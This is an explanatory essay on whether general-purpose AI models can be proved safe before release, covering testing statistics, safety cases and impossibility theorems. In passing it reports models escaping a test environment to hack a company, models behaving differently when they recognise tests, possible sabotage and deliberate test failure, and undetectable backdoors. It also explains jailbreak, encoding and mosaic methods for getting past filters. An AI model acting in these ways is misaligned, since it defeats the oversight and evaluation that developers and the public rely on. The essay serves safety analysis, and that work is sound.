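# Can a General-Purpose AI Model Be Proved Safe Before Release?

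## What it would mean to prove a general-purpose AI model safe before release

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, while a narrow AI model does a single job such as ranking search results or playing chess. Large language models, which produce text and computer code in response to written instructions, are the best-known general-purpose models. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose systems in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

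Some researchers and legislators want prove-first release, a rule under which a developer may release a powerful model only after showing that it is safe to a stated standard. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should bear the burden of showing safety, and that the standard should be at least as strict as the one for aircraft or nuclear power plants. Legislators have tried to write versions of this rule into law, including in California's SB 1047 of 2024. The usual objection is that no developer could comply, because users can type anything into the model, nobody can write down exactly what "safe" means, and nobody knows what people will do with the model later. The strength of this objection depends on what "proof" means and, to some extent, on what "release" means.

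### From training to release

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict text by processing an enormous quantity of it, while an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The network handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Post-training then makes the network useful, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs developers want and penalises the ones they don't. The result is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. Evidence about a model may not apply to a system that contains it, or vice versa.

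Testing goes on during and after training. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do rather than what it usually does. In red-teaming, testers attack the model to find harmful behaviour before outsiders do. Many of their attacks are jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards (its training to refuse harmful requests, its filters, its monitoring) and make it produce harmful content.

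Use then widens in steps. A company often starts with internal deployment, in which only its own organisation has access. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this arrangement can be temporary or permanent. Limited access may come next. Fortune (2025) described "staged deployment", in which a developer lets in a small group of testers and studies the results before admitting more users. At general release, anyone can reach the model through an app or through an interface that lets other companies' software call it. The developer still holds the weights, so it can watch what people do, change the filters or withdraw the model. It loses that control if it publishes the weights for download, because anyone can then run or alter the open-weight model and nobody can recall it.

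"Before release" could refer to any of several moments, and a model can cause harm before all of them. In 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. The models were running as AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human oversight. A rule that applied only on the day of public launch would have come too late to prevent the attack.

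### Four meanings of proof

To a mathematician, proving a system safe means deriving by logic that it meets a specification, an exact statement of what it must and must not do. Engineers call this formal verification. The proof holds for every input the specification covers, including inputs that no tester has thought of, but it establishes only what the specification states. For example, a proof that a program never sends files outside the company network does not cover what the program writes in those files. If the specification concerns effects in the world, such as injuries, the prover also needs a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues call this a world model and make it one of the three parts of their design, along with the specification and a verifier. The proof is then only as reliable as the world model, and it also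 assumes that the software in use is the same software the prover analysed.

Tests can support a statistical bound, a claim that the failure rate is probably below some number. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, from which one may conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles under the same conditions. That conclusion is fairly weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has about a 37% chance of finishing a million miles without a failure, so a careful tester would want several million. The bound also assumes that the future will resemble the test, and more miles would not help with that. Human drivers might become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and the bound would no longer hold even though the car had not changed.

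The assumption is weaker for language models, because some users go looking for failures. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its public launch, despite months of detailed evaluation. A red-team exercise that finds nothing gives no numerical estimate of risk, since the testers may have missed a serious flaw. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. If a model can do this, even a large set of tests with no failures may show only how it behaves in tests.

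A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to industries such as energy and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough. In the paper's account, a safety case must state its objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which it holds, and the reader starts by presuming that the system is unsafe.

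Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tries (an inability argument). The evidence includes evaluation reports, red lines that experts have set for dangerous capabilities, and the findings of outside red-teamers. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be sound, and it is hard to see how evaluation scores and expert opinion could support a figure as small as one in ten million.

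A safety case can use both mathematical proofs and statistical bounds as evidence, and it explains why that evidence is sufficient. The explanation depends on the developer having thought of every important way harm could occur, and on a competent reviewer having tried to find flaws in it. Critics in other industries say that safety cases give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues grant that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

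Approval by an outside examiner addresses a different worry, that developers are judging the safety of their own models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have the government define the hazards and independent examiners verify the safeguards, modeled on federal oversight of nuclear plants and large financial institutions. Approval would establish that somebody with no stake in the product had looked at the evidence and found that it met the standard. It would add no new evidence unless the examiner also ran tests. It also assumes that the standard is right and that the examiner is competent, has enough access and is independent. Independence could be hard to ensure if developers pay their own evaluators, which a bill drafted by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, would allow provided the payment did not affect the evaluators'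 independence.

Outside review doesn't necessarily put the burden of proof on the developer, either. Under Anthropic's draft, as Tom's Hardware describes it, an evaluator who finds an imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, must report it to the Commerce Department. The department must then take its evidence to a federal judge, who decides whether to halt the release. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer could presumably release the model, whereas a rule requiring proof of safety first would block the release.

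### A lift controller and a language model

A lift in a ten-storey building makes the three objections easier to see. Its controller takes input from ten buttons in the cab, eighteen on the landings and a few sensors. The cab can be in ten positions, the door can be open or shut, and the motor can be going up, going down or standing still. Combined with every possible set of pressed buttons, that makes about 16 billion situations. A computer that checks a million of them per second will finish in four and a half hours, so an engineer can establish that the controller never runs the motor while the door is open.

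A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 100,000^100, or 10^500, different prompts of 100 tokens, roughly a paragraph. A machine testing a trillion prompts per second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^30. Most of the 10^500 are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10^100 prompts, and real prompts can be far longer. An engineer can test a bridge at a few loads and interpolate, but a tester can't assume that a model will respond alike to similar prompts. Researchers have bypassed models' safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense, and other safeguards have failed when the prompt was in a language uncommon in the training data.

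There are too many possible prompts to check one at a time, but proofs do not usually work that way. A mathematician can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even without listing the even numbers, and a proof about a neural network could in principle cover whole regions of input at once. Finding an argument that covers such a region is hard. A large model has billions or trillions of weights, and researchers often cannot trace how one particular input leads to its output, let alone how all inputs of some kind do.

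The lack of a specification is, to my mind's eye of a practical engineer, the deeper difficulty.

The lift's rule fits in one sentence, but turning the obvious rule for the language model, "cause no harm", into a specification requires formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that neither is easy to define, though theoretical proposals exist. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, hold that danger is partly subjective, since Alice may count a program as safe if it damages Bob and spares her. Harm also depends on facts outside the text. A paragraph about which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed protects one reader and helps another cause harm, and a rule about the text alone cannot distinguish the two uses. With narrow AI, developers could at least calculate accuracy against a task they had fixed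 in advance. Open-ended output has no settled standard of correctness, as *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) notes in a discussion of policing.

These are strong objections to a complete specification of safety, but weaker ones to a partial specification. The lift's rule is partial, because it doesn't cover fire or a snapped cable, and a lift that never moved would satisfy it. A specification can rule out an event that kills 1,000 people without a full theory of harm, although linking such an event to what a model writes remains hard.

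Unlike a lift, which stays in its shaft, a language model is put to new uses after release. Other companies build it into products for hospitals, banks and schools, connect it to new tools and train it further on their own data. If safety is a property of a model in a particular setting, a proof before release could not specify most of the conditions it had to cover, because most of those settings do not exist yet. The model's abilities can also grow after release, since better tools and more computing power at the time of use can get more out of the same weights.

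Developers can respond to this by narrowing the claim. In a bounded deployment, a developer releases the model only to stated users, for stated uses or behind stated safeguards, and has to show safety only within those limits. A claim can also have an expiry date. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for a year of improvement in prompting and tools and for a certain amount of further training. Once the model has used up that margin, the developer must prepare a new safety case. Neither approach works well with open weights, because the developer can no longer enforce the limits or withdraw the model when the case expires.

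### Certainty and proof

Even if all three objections succeed, they show only that nobody can be certain a general-purpose model is safe in every use. It doesn't follow that nobody can prove anything useful about the model, though people often assume that it does without noticing. By the figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers still can't be certain that a given bridge will stand, but they can show that it very probably will, and the public reasonably expects them to.

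In a post that sketches safety cases for more dangerous future models, Anthropic says a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is "probably infeasible". It still thinks a safety case should be a clear and checkable argument, ideally one that bounds the probability of catastrophe.

A more modest claim, that nobody can yet prove a general-purpose model safe, is harder to dismiss. In mature safety-critical industries, systems often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. Computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If so, a strict rule requiring proof before release would for now block every model it applied to. Opponents can call that effectively a ban, and supporters can reply that a product should wait until its maker can show it is safe. They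 disagree about how much risk to accept, which leaves open whether a developer could meet a lower standard, or the same standard in a narrower setting.

Any claim to have proved a model safe therefore needs unpacking, and five questions do most of the work:

1. What did somebody actually show: that a failure cannot happen, that it is rare, or that testers did not find one?
2. For which system, and in which setting?
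3. To what confidence?
4. On which assumptions?
5. For how long does the result hold, and what would end it?

The proof for the lift shows that the controller in that building never runs the motor with the door open. We can be about as confident in the proof as we are in the checking program. It assumes that the door sensor works, and it holds until somebody changes the software or the wiring. In the evaluation of ChatGPT before its launch, testers found some failures and missed others, and they gave no level of confidence. Their results depended on the public behaving roughly as they had.

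## Proof by testing: aircraft software, self-driving cars and language models

Aviation engineers had to show that software was safe long before AI developers did. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the best-known target for civil airliners as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this target would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and flight software is only one of many systems on board that can fail.

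Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated for NASA how long it would take to confirm by testing that a flight computer fails at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. A computer that just met this target would run for ten billion hours, on average, before failing, so testers with a single copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but fault-tolerant flight systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

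Butler and Finelli also tried some shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they turn up and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed the first few bugs. At that rate, the program would have reached the aircraft target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would have taken about 340,000 years. Another shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when the computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, probably because some inputs are hard for every programmer. Putting a filter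 in front of a language model may have the same problem, since a prompt that fools the model may well fool the filter too.

Littlewood and Strigini asked how much a failure-free test should change an observer's opinion of software. If the observer starts with no opinion, 1,000 hours without a failure give even odds that the next 1,000 will also be failure-free. Even odds on a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours of testing first. Starting with an opinion helps only a little. An observer who wants even odds on a million failure-free hours after testing for a thousand must more or less believe in the million before the test begins. A good track record doesn't justify that much belief, because after ten successes in ten projects, their formula gives only an 11 in 12 chance that the same method will succeed again.

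Regulators still let airliners fly because they certify the software on other grounds. The industry guideline of the time asked for good development practice and documentation rather than a numerical failure rate, because no available method could support such a number. In their guidance, British nuclear inspectors instead capped the reliability they would credit to safety software at one failure in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed higher reliability had to have separate protection. The aircraft standard that Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to match was therefore not a measured failure rate for software.

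### The rule of three

The arithmetic behind these results is short. Suppose a system has the same small chance p of failing in every test, and the tests are independent. The chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that a clean run leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians therefore say that n tests without a failure support a failure rate below 3/n at 95% confidence.

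Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The American death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Three divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The test is also hard to pass. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would have three deaths, on average, in 275 million miles, and would have only a one in twenty chance of having none. To have an 80% chance of passing, a car would have to be about thirteen times as safe as a human. The tester could allow one death and extend the trial to about 435 million miles, but a rule that requires proof at 95% confidence will always hold back some products that are safe enough. Whether that is acceptable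 depends on how much harm a failure would do.

### A billion requests a day

Suppose a chat service answers a billion requests a day, or 365 billion a year, which is a plausible scale for a large service. To show that its model will cause fewer than one catastrophe a year on average, the developer must show a failure rate below one in 365 billion requests. By the rule of three, that takes 3 × 365 billion, or about 1.1 trillion, tests without a catastrophe.

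That is three years of traffic whatever the volume, because a busier service needs a proportionally lower failure rate. Running the tests faster than real time would require more computing power than the whole service uses. One catastrophe a year is also far too many. Testing alone would need 30 million years of traffic without a failure to support the one-in-ten-million yearly target in Buhl and colleagues' sketch.

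Someone also has to check the answers. An automated grader that raised a false alarm once in a million answers would flag 1.1 million harmless answers for people to read. If it missed half of the harmful answers, the tester would need twice as many tests.

Developers could run far fewer tests by testing only the requests that could lead to mass casualties. Most requests are for things like recipes, homework and code, and it is hard to see how those could. If only one request in a million could, and testers could pick those out, then 1.1 million tests on them without a failure would support the same claim as 1.1 trillion on requests of every kind. A developer can run 1.1 million tests. But testers would need to know which requests are dangerous and how often people will send each kind, and nobody knows this very well for a new model.

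### Where the assumptions fail

The rule of three holds only if the tests represent real use. Littlewood and Strigini raised this problem in 1993, noting that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another and that nobody could predict it at one site from tests at another. Language models make the problem worse.

Attackers can try more often than testers do. If a jailbreak works once in 10,000 tries, a tester who tries it 100 times will most likely see no failure, while an attacker who tries it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of success. The attacker can then publish it, making a rare input common. The failure rate per request therefore depends partly on the attackers.

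Attackers also don't stop at one prompt. In its recommendations *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), Anthropic warns that a safety claim is only as good as the evaluation behind it. One of its main criticisms is of single-prompt tests, because a user can lead a model towards a harmful answer gradually. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari describes Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam as an effort to find a partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but the conversation as a whole shows that the user is targeting vulnerable people.

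Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user, so that each message responds to the previous answer, and failing the tested model if any reply is inappropriate. It also wants developers to use new test questions, in case the old ones have leaked into the training data, and to count needless refusals as well as harmful answers. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, it also asks them to check AI graders against human experts and report statistical uncertainty.

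Evidence from outside Anthropic supports the point about conversations. *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 commercial models with both single prompts and longer exchanges. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded a few percent of the time with one prompt and nearly 25% of the time over several turns. Attacks on Amazon's three Nova models succeeded less often over several turns than with one prompt, so a developer can't estimate the multi-turn rate by multiplying the single-prompt rate by some factor.

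For the rule of three, each test is therefore a whole conversation rather than a single request. Conversations are longer, more varied and more expensive to test. The simulated user is also only a guess at how real users behave, so the tests are more realistic but still not a random sample of real use.

Both a model and the way people use it also change over time. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to become confident in repaired software is to run it for a long time. A developer that retrains its model every few months would never finish a three-year test of any version.

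### Models that recognise a test

A model's ability to tell tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, probably comes from text about AI testing in its training data and from cues that a scenario is artificial. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate at which a model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. They also found evidence that judging a scenario to be a test led models to take fewer covert, rule-breaking actions.

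The 20.6% may be too low, because a model could respond to the cues without writing about them. Evaluation awareness remained a concern in later reviews. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. METR disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

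If a model recognised a random fifth of the tests and behaved perfectly in those, the tester would lose a fifth of the evidence, and the bound would rise only from 3/n to about 3.8/n. But the recognised tests are unlikely to be a random fifth. A staged chance to steal the model's weights probably looks more like a test than a request for a recipe does, so the tests that matter most may provide the least evidence. Testing can also fail even if the model recognises no tests, because under standard cryptographic assumptions a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors in some models that no efficient test will find.

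More realistic tests would help, but they can be dangerous. After its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access, according to Ryan. A test environment without the internet is safer to run but presumably easier for a model to recognise as a test. Tests of dangerous capability avoid part of this difficulty because they don't depend on how often the model misbehaves, though a model could fail one on purpose.

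### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

The best reply to the 1.1 trillion figure is that testers can measure how close the model comes to failing and extrapolate, without waiting for a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 9,999 times and dangerous instructions once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. A prompt that fails once in a thousand tries and one that fails once in a billion will both probably pass a single test, but the first is far more worrying. Measuring these probabilities gives a tester information even from prompts that pass.

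Jones and colleagues then estimate how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare each one is. They then extend the line to prompts rarer than any in the test. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which the relationship between the score and the logarithm of rarity is approximately linear.

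Suppose, as an invented example, that the riskiest prompt in a hundred has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10^−6), and the riskiest in a thousand has one in ten thousand (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 should then succeed about once in 460 tries, the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60, and the riskiest in a million about once in 15. The tester can therefore predict that a large release will produce harmful output without having seen any in testing.

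To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without refusal training write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be, mostly by measuring how likely the model was to produce one specific harmful sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. These are good results for a forecast of unobserved events, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some of the misses must have been very large.

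They also forecast the chance that at least one of many prompts produces the harmful answer, which can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to. If 500,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing it, at least one almost certainly will.

One practical obstacle is that a tester may have to ask the same question a huge number of times to measure a tiny probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a shortcut called importance sampling. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make a similar but less safe version, collect harmful answers from it, and correct for how much likelier it was to give them. If an answer is a thousand times likelier from the unsafe version, it counts for a thousandth as much.

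These methods reduce the number of tests needed, but they still assume that the test prompts resemble the real ones. Jones and colleagues say they did not study changes in the kind of prompt, or attackers who adapt to the model. They also tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from a million test prompts to a year of the imaginary chat service would span more than five. They think the method would extend that far but lacked the resources to check.

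*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a less optimistic assessment of forecasts that extrapolate from the highest scores in this way. It shows mathematically that they can be far too low whenever the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt that real users send. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven language models in the study. The behaviour was mild (starting a reply with an offensive word), but errors that always make a model look safer than it is are the worst kind for a developer who has to prove safety.

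The paper proposes training the model so that its rare failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, a model with a deliberate weakness to jailbreaks and a simple game with rare traps, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 without spoiling the model's main behaviour. Littlewood and Strigini similarly advised engineers to design systems for validation. The approach seems promising, but nobody has shown that it works on models as large as those companies release.

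Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing to make their forecasts after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probabilities in real traffic and estimate how much longer the service can run at low risk. Using real prompts would remove much of the worry about unrepresentative tests, but the developer would have to release the model to get them.

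## Impossibility theorems: what they rule out and what they leave open

A test covers only the inputs that testers try, or similar ones. A proof could cover the rest, but some writers argue that mathematics rules out any such proof for a general-purpose model. Most of them rely on Rice's theorem, a result from the early 1950s about computer programs. Three newer theorems concern language models and other trained systems more directly.

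### Rice's theorem

Anyone can check a program's syntactic properties, such as containing more than a hundred lines, by reading the code. Its semantic properties, such as never deleting a file, depend on what it does when it runs. Rice's theorem rules out any algorithm that correctly decides, for every program, whether it has a given semantic property, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. "Never causes harm" would be such a property if harm were defined.

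The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a checker could always do this correctly. A programmer could then write a contrary program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no such checker exists. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) compare the contrary program to an author who looks up a library catalogue's prediction about whether she will write a sequel and does the opposite.

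No safety checker can always tell whether a program will ever delete a file, because such a checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To find out whether some program T stops, a programmer could write a new program that simulates T in isolation and deletes a file if T stops. Checking whether the new program ever deletes a file would then show whether T stops. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) uses the same construction with harm to humans in place of the deleted file.

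The proof assumes that the checker must answer correctly for every program, including programs designed to defeat it, and that the programs run on Turing machines. These are idealised computers with unlimited memory and time.

### All programs and one program

In Rice's theorem, "undecidable" describes an infinite collection of questions, not any particular system. A single program either deletes a file at some point or doesn't, so one of two very short algorithms ("print yes" or "print no") gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which.

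Programmers often prove things about particular programs. For example, a program might print 0, then keep adding 2 and printing the result forever. It never prints an odd number, because 0 is even and an even number plus 2 is even. That proof covers infinitely many steps, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out, because the proof only has to work for one program. Engineers have written machine-checked proofs for much larger systems, including the operating-system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert.

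A checker can also handle many programs if it may answer "don't know". Compilers for many programming languages reject any program that they cannot show to be free of certain errors, including some that would have run correctly. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) describes this as trading flexibility for reliability. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) shows that some loss of flexibility is unavoidable, because any fixed set of rules that approves only safe programs will miss some safe ones.

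Regulators who adopt a prove-first rule deliberately accept this limitation. They don't need a method that works on every program, because the developer submits one model and one proof, and checking a finished formal proof is mechanical.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem, unlike Rice's theorem, limits what can be proved about a single program. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic and that a machine can list leaves some true statements unprovable, including some about programs. For example, a program might derive one consequence of the axioms after another and delete a file if it ever finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program is harmless, but nobody can prove this from those axioms alone. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) constructs a similar program around an AI verifier. The program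 runs the verifier on its own code and misbehaves only if the verifier approves it. An accurate verifier can therefore never approve it, so the program always behaves well, and a person who trusts the verifier can work this out even though the verifier cannot report it.

If one method of proof cannot establish that a particular program is safe, a stronger method may still succeed. The known examples of such programs are mostly ones that refer to the method used to check them, and nobody has shown that a language model is among them. If a system has bounded inputs and a bounded running time, any true safety property of its results can be proved by running it on every input and checking them, though the proof may be impractically long.

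Even for arbitrary machines, the question is less settled than people often suggest. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) replies to *Superintelligence cannot be contained* with a formal account of traits such as being moral or contained. It concludes that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has them.

### Systems that always stop

A language model's network performs a fixed amount of calculation for each token, and the software around it normally limits the number of input and output tokens. There are 2^L possible inputs of L bits. Melo and colleagues point out that a computer could run the model on all of them and pass each answer to a "judge function", a program that labels an answer acceptable or not. The safety of such a model is therefore decidable, provided that the judge function labels answers correctly.

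One proposed response to these theorems is for developers to build systems from a few components with proven properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties, rather than take an arbitrary trained model and ask whether it is safe. This still allows infinitely many systems. In a simple version, the system includes a judge that accepts or rejects the model's answers, and it replaces any rejected answer with a stock answer that the judge accepts. Its output therefore satisfies the judge by construction, whatever network the system contains.

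Agents bring the difficulty back, because a program that calls the model repeatedly until the model signals that the task is finished may never stop, and the judge may never receive a final answer to check. Melo and colleagues propose limiting the total number of steps, or using a design that pushes the system towards a final state after enough steps. They add that stopping does not make a system safe, and only means that a computer could in principle determine whether it is.

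In practice, the computer may take far too long. Chess is finite, so a computer could in principle work out perfect play, but nobody can search its roughly 10^44 positions. Melo and colleagues want designers to keep the number of states a checker must enumerate to around 2^80 rather than 2^1,000,000. Even 2^80 states cover only ten characters of plain text, and a machine checking a trillion cases per second would need about 38,000 years to check them all. Checking every possible paragraph-long prompt this way is therefore infeasible.

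Proofs that cover many inputs at once also have limits. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that verifying a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, which means that every known general method takes impractically long on the hardest large cases. The paper rightly calls such findings worst-case results. A particular network and property may be much easier to verify, but the only way to find out how much easier is to try.

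The other weakness is the judge, which Melo and colleagues say is the main difficulty to define in practice. The judge is trivial for an image classifier that must report a confidence between 0 and 1. But nobody has a judge that can always tell whether a chatbot's answer would help someone commit a serious crime, and there is an argument that no judge could do this from the chatbot's answers alone.

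### Filters and what they cannot see

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues study filters that judge text by its meaning. They start with Rice's theorem, which implies that no filter can always work out what a program written by a language model will do. They concede that the theorem "does not technically apply" to real systems, which have bounded text and memory, and prove another theorem that does.

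Suppose the model can write its answer in any code the user describes, and the user can decode it. A harmful text is just as harmful in code, so a filter that blocks the text should also block the coded version. But the filter has no access to the user's code. If it allows some texts and blocks others, the user can choose a code that pairs allowed texts with blocked ones, so any allowed answer could stand for a forbidden one. A filter that treats coded and plain harm alike must therefore allow everything or block everything.

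The proof includes codes that would be useless to an attacker. If the word "yes" stands for a set of instructions, the user must already have those instructions. Useful codes transform text by a general rule, and a filter could block any answer it cannot decode, though it would also block some answers to honest users. The proof also assumes that the model can apply the code accurately, but Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a model may need extra tools to do so. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect filter under assumptions that favor the attacker, and it does not estimate how often a good filter would fail.

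Their other argument concerns what they call mosaic prompts, which work without codes. A user can request the parts of a malicious program in separate conversations, and each part may be ordinary software with honest uses. The harm arises only when the user assembles them, so even a filter that judged each answer perfectly would let every part through. The attacker must know how the parts fit together or learn it from the model, and someone who already knows may have little need for the model. Still, a filter cannot distinguish that person from an honest programmer by reading one answer.

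Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem, controlling who has access and monitoring what each user does over time. Their results do not rule out a proof about a whole service that includes such controls. The specification would be harder to write, though, because it would have to cover what a person can assemble from many answers, perhaps using several accounts or several companies' models.

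### Behaviour that training leaves behind

A developer might prefer to train the harmful behaviour out of the model. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give every sentence a score from −1 to +1 for some kind of behaviour, such as politeness. They then treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one that behaves badly (P₋) and one that behaves well (P₊):

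P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The number α is the weight of the bad source before anyone types a prompt, and safety training is meant to make it small. Under the theorem, if α is above zero, however small, some prompt will make the model behave almost as badly as the bad source would alone.

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which source is producing the text. Each sentence typical of the bad source multiplies the odds in its favour by roughly e^β, where β measures how easily one can tell the two sources apart. Exponential growth soon overwhelms a small starting weight, and a sufficient prompt length, in sentences, is

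(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

where ε is the gap that may remain between the model's average score and the upper limit of the bad source's.

For Meta's LLaMA models, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for behaviours such as agreeableness. With ε set to 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of one to seven sentences. Either cutting α by a factor of a thousand or generating a thousand answers and picking the best-behaved would add less than a sentence and a half. In a conversation the user needs more text, because each refusal by the model counts as evidence for the good component. In an experiment on a chat version of Llama 2, the length needed roughly matched the prediction. However, Wolf and colleagues could not extract the model's real components, so they used a separately trained model in place of the bad one.

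The abstract of "Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models" refers to any behaviour that has a finite probability, but its theorem requires more. The theorem treats the model as a mixture of a good and a bad source of text. The bad source must behave badly after every possible prompt, and it must remain distinguishable from the good source however long the text becomes. A model that produces one dangerous sentence in a billion answers need not contain such a source. The theorem also assumes that the weights stay fixed and that users can write long enough prompts.

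Removing the behaviour completely would make α zero, and the theorem would no longer apply, but Wolf and colleagues give no way to do this or to confirm that someone has done it. They suggest that limiting prompt length could protect a well-trained model, though by their figures the limit might have to be a few sentences, which would rule out much of what people use these models for. They also recommend methods that control the model while it runs.

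If the assumptions hold, the theorem rules out any claim that training alone has made a model safe against every prompt. A developer can still make claims about how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, or about a system with other safeguards around the model. The developer can also argue that the model lacks the knowledge to do serious harm, since these prompts bring out only what the model has retained.

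### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

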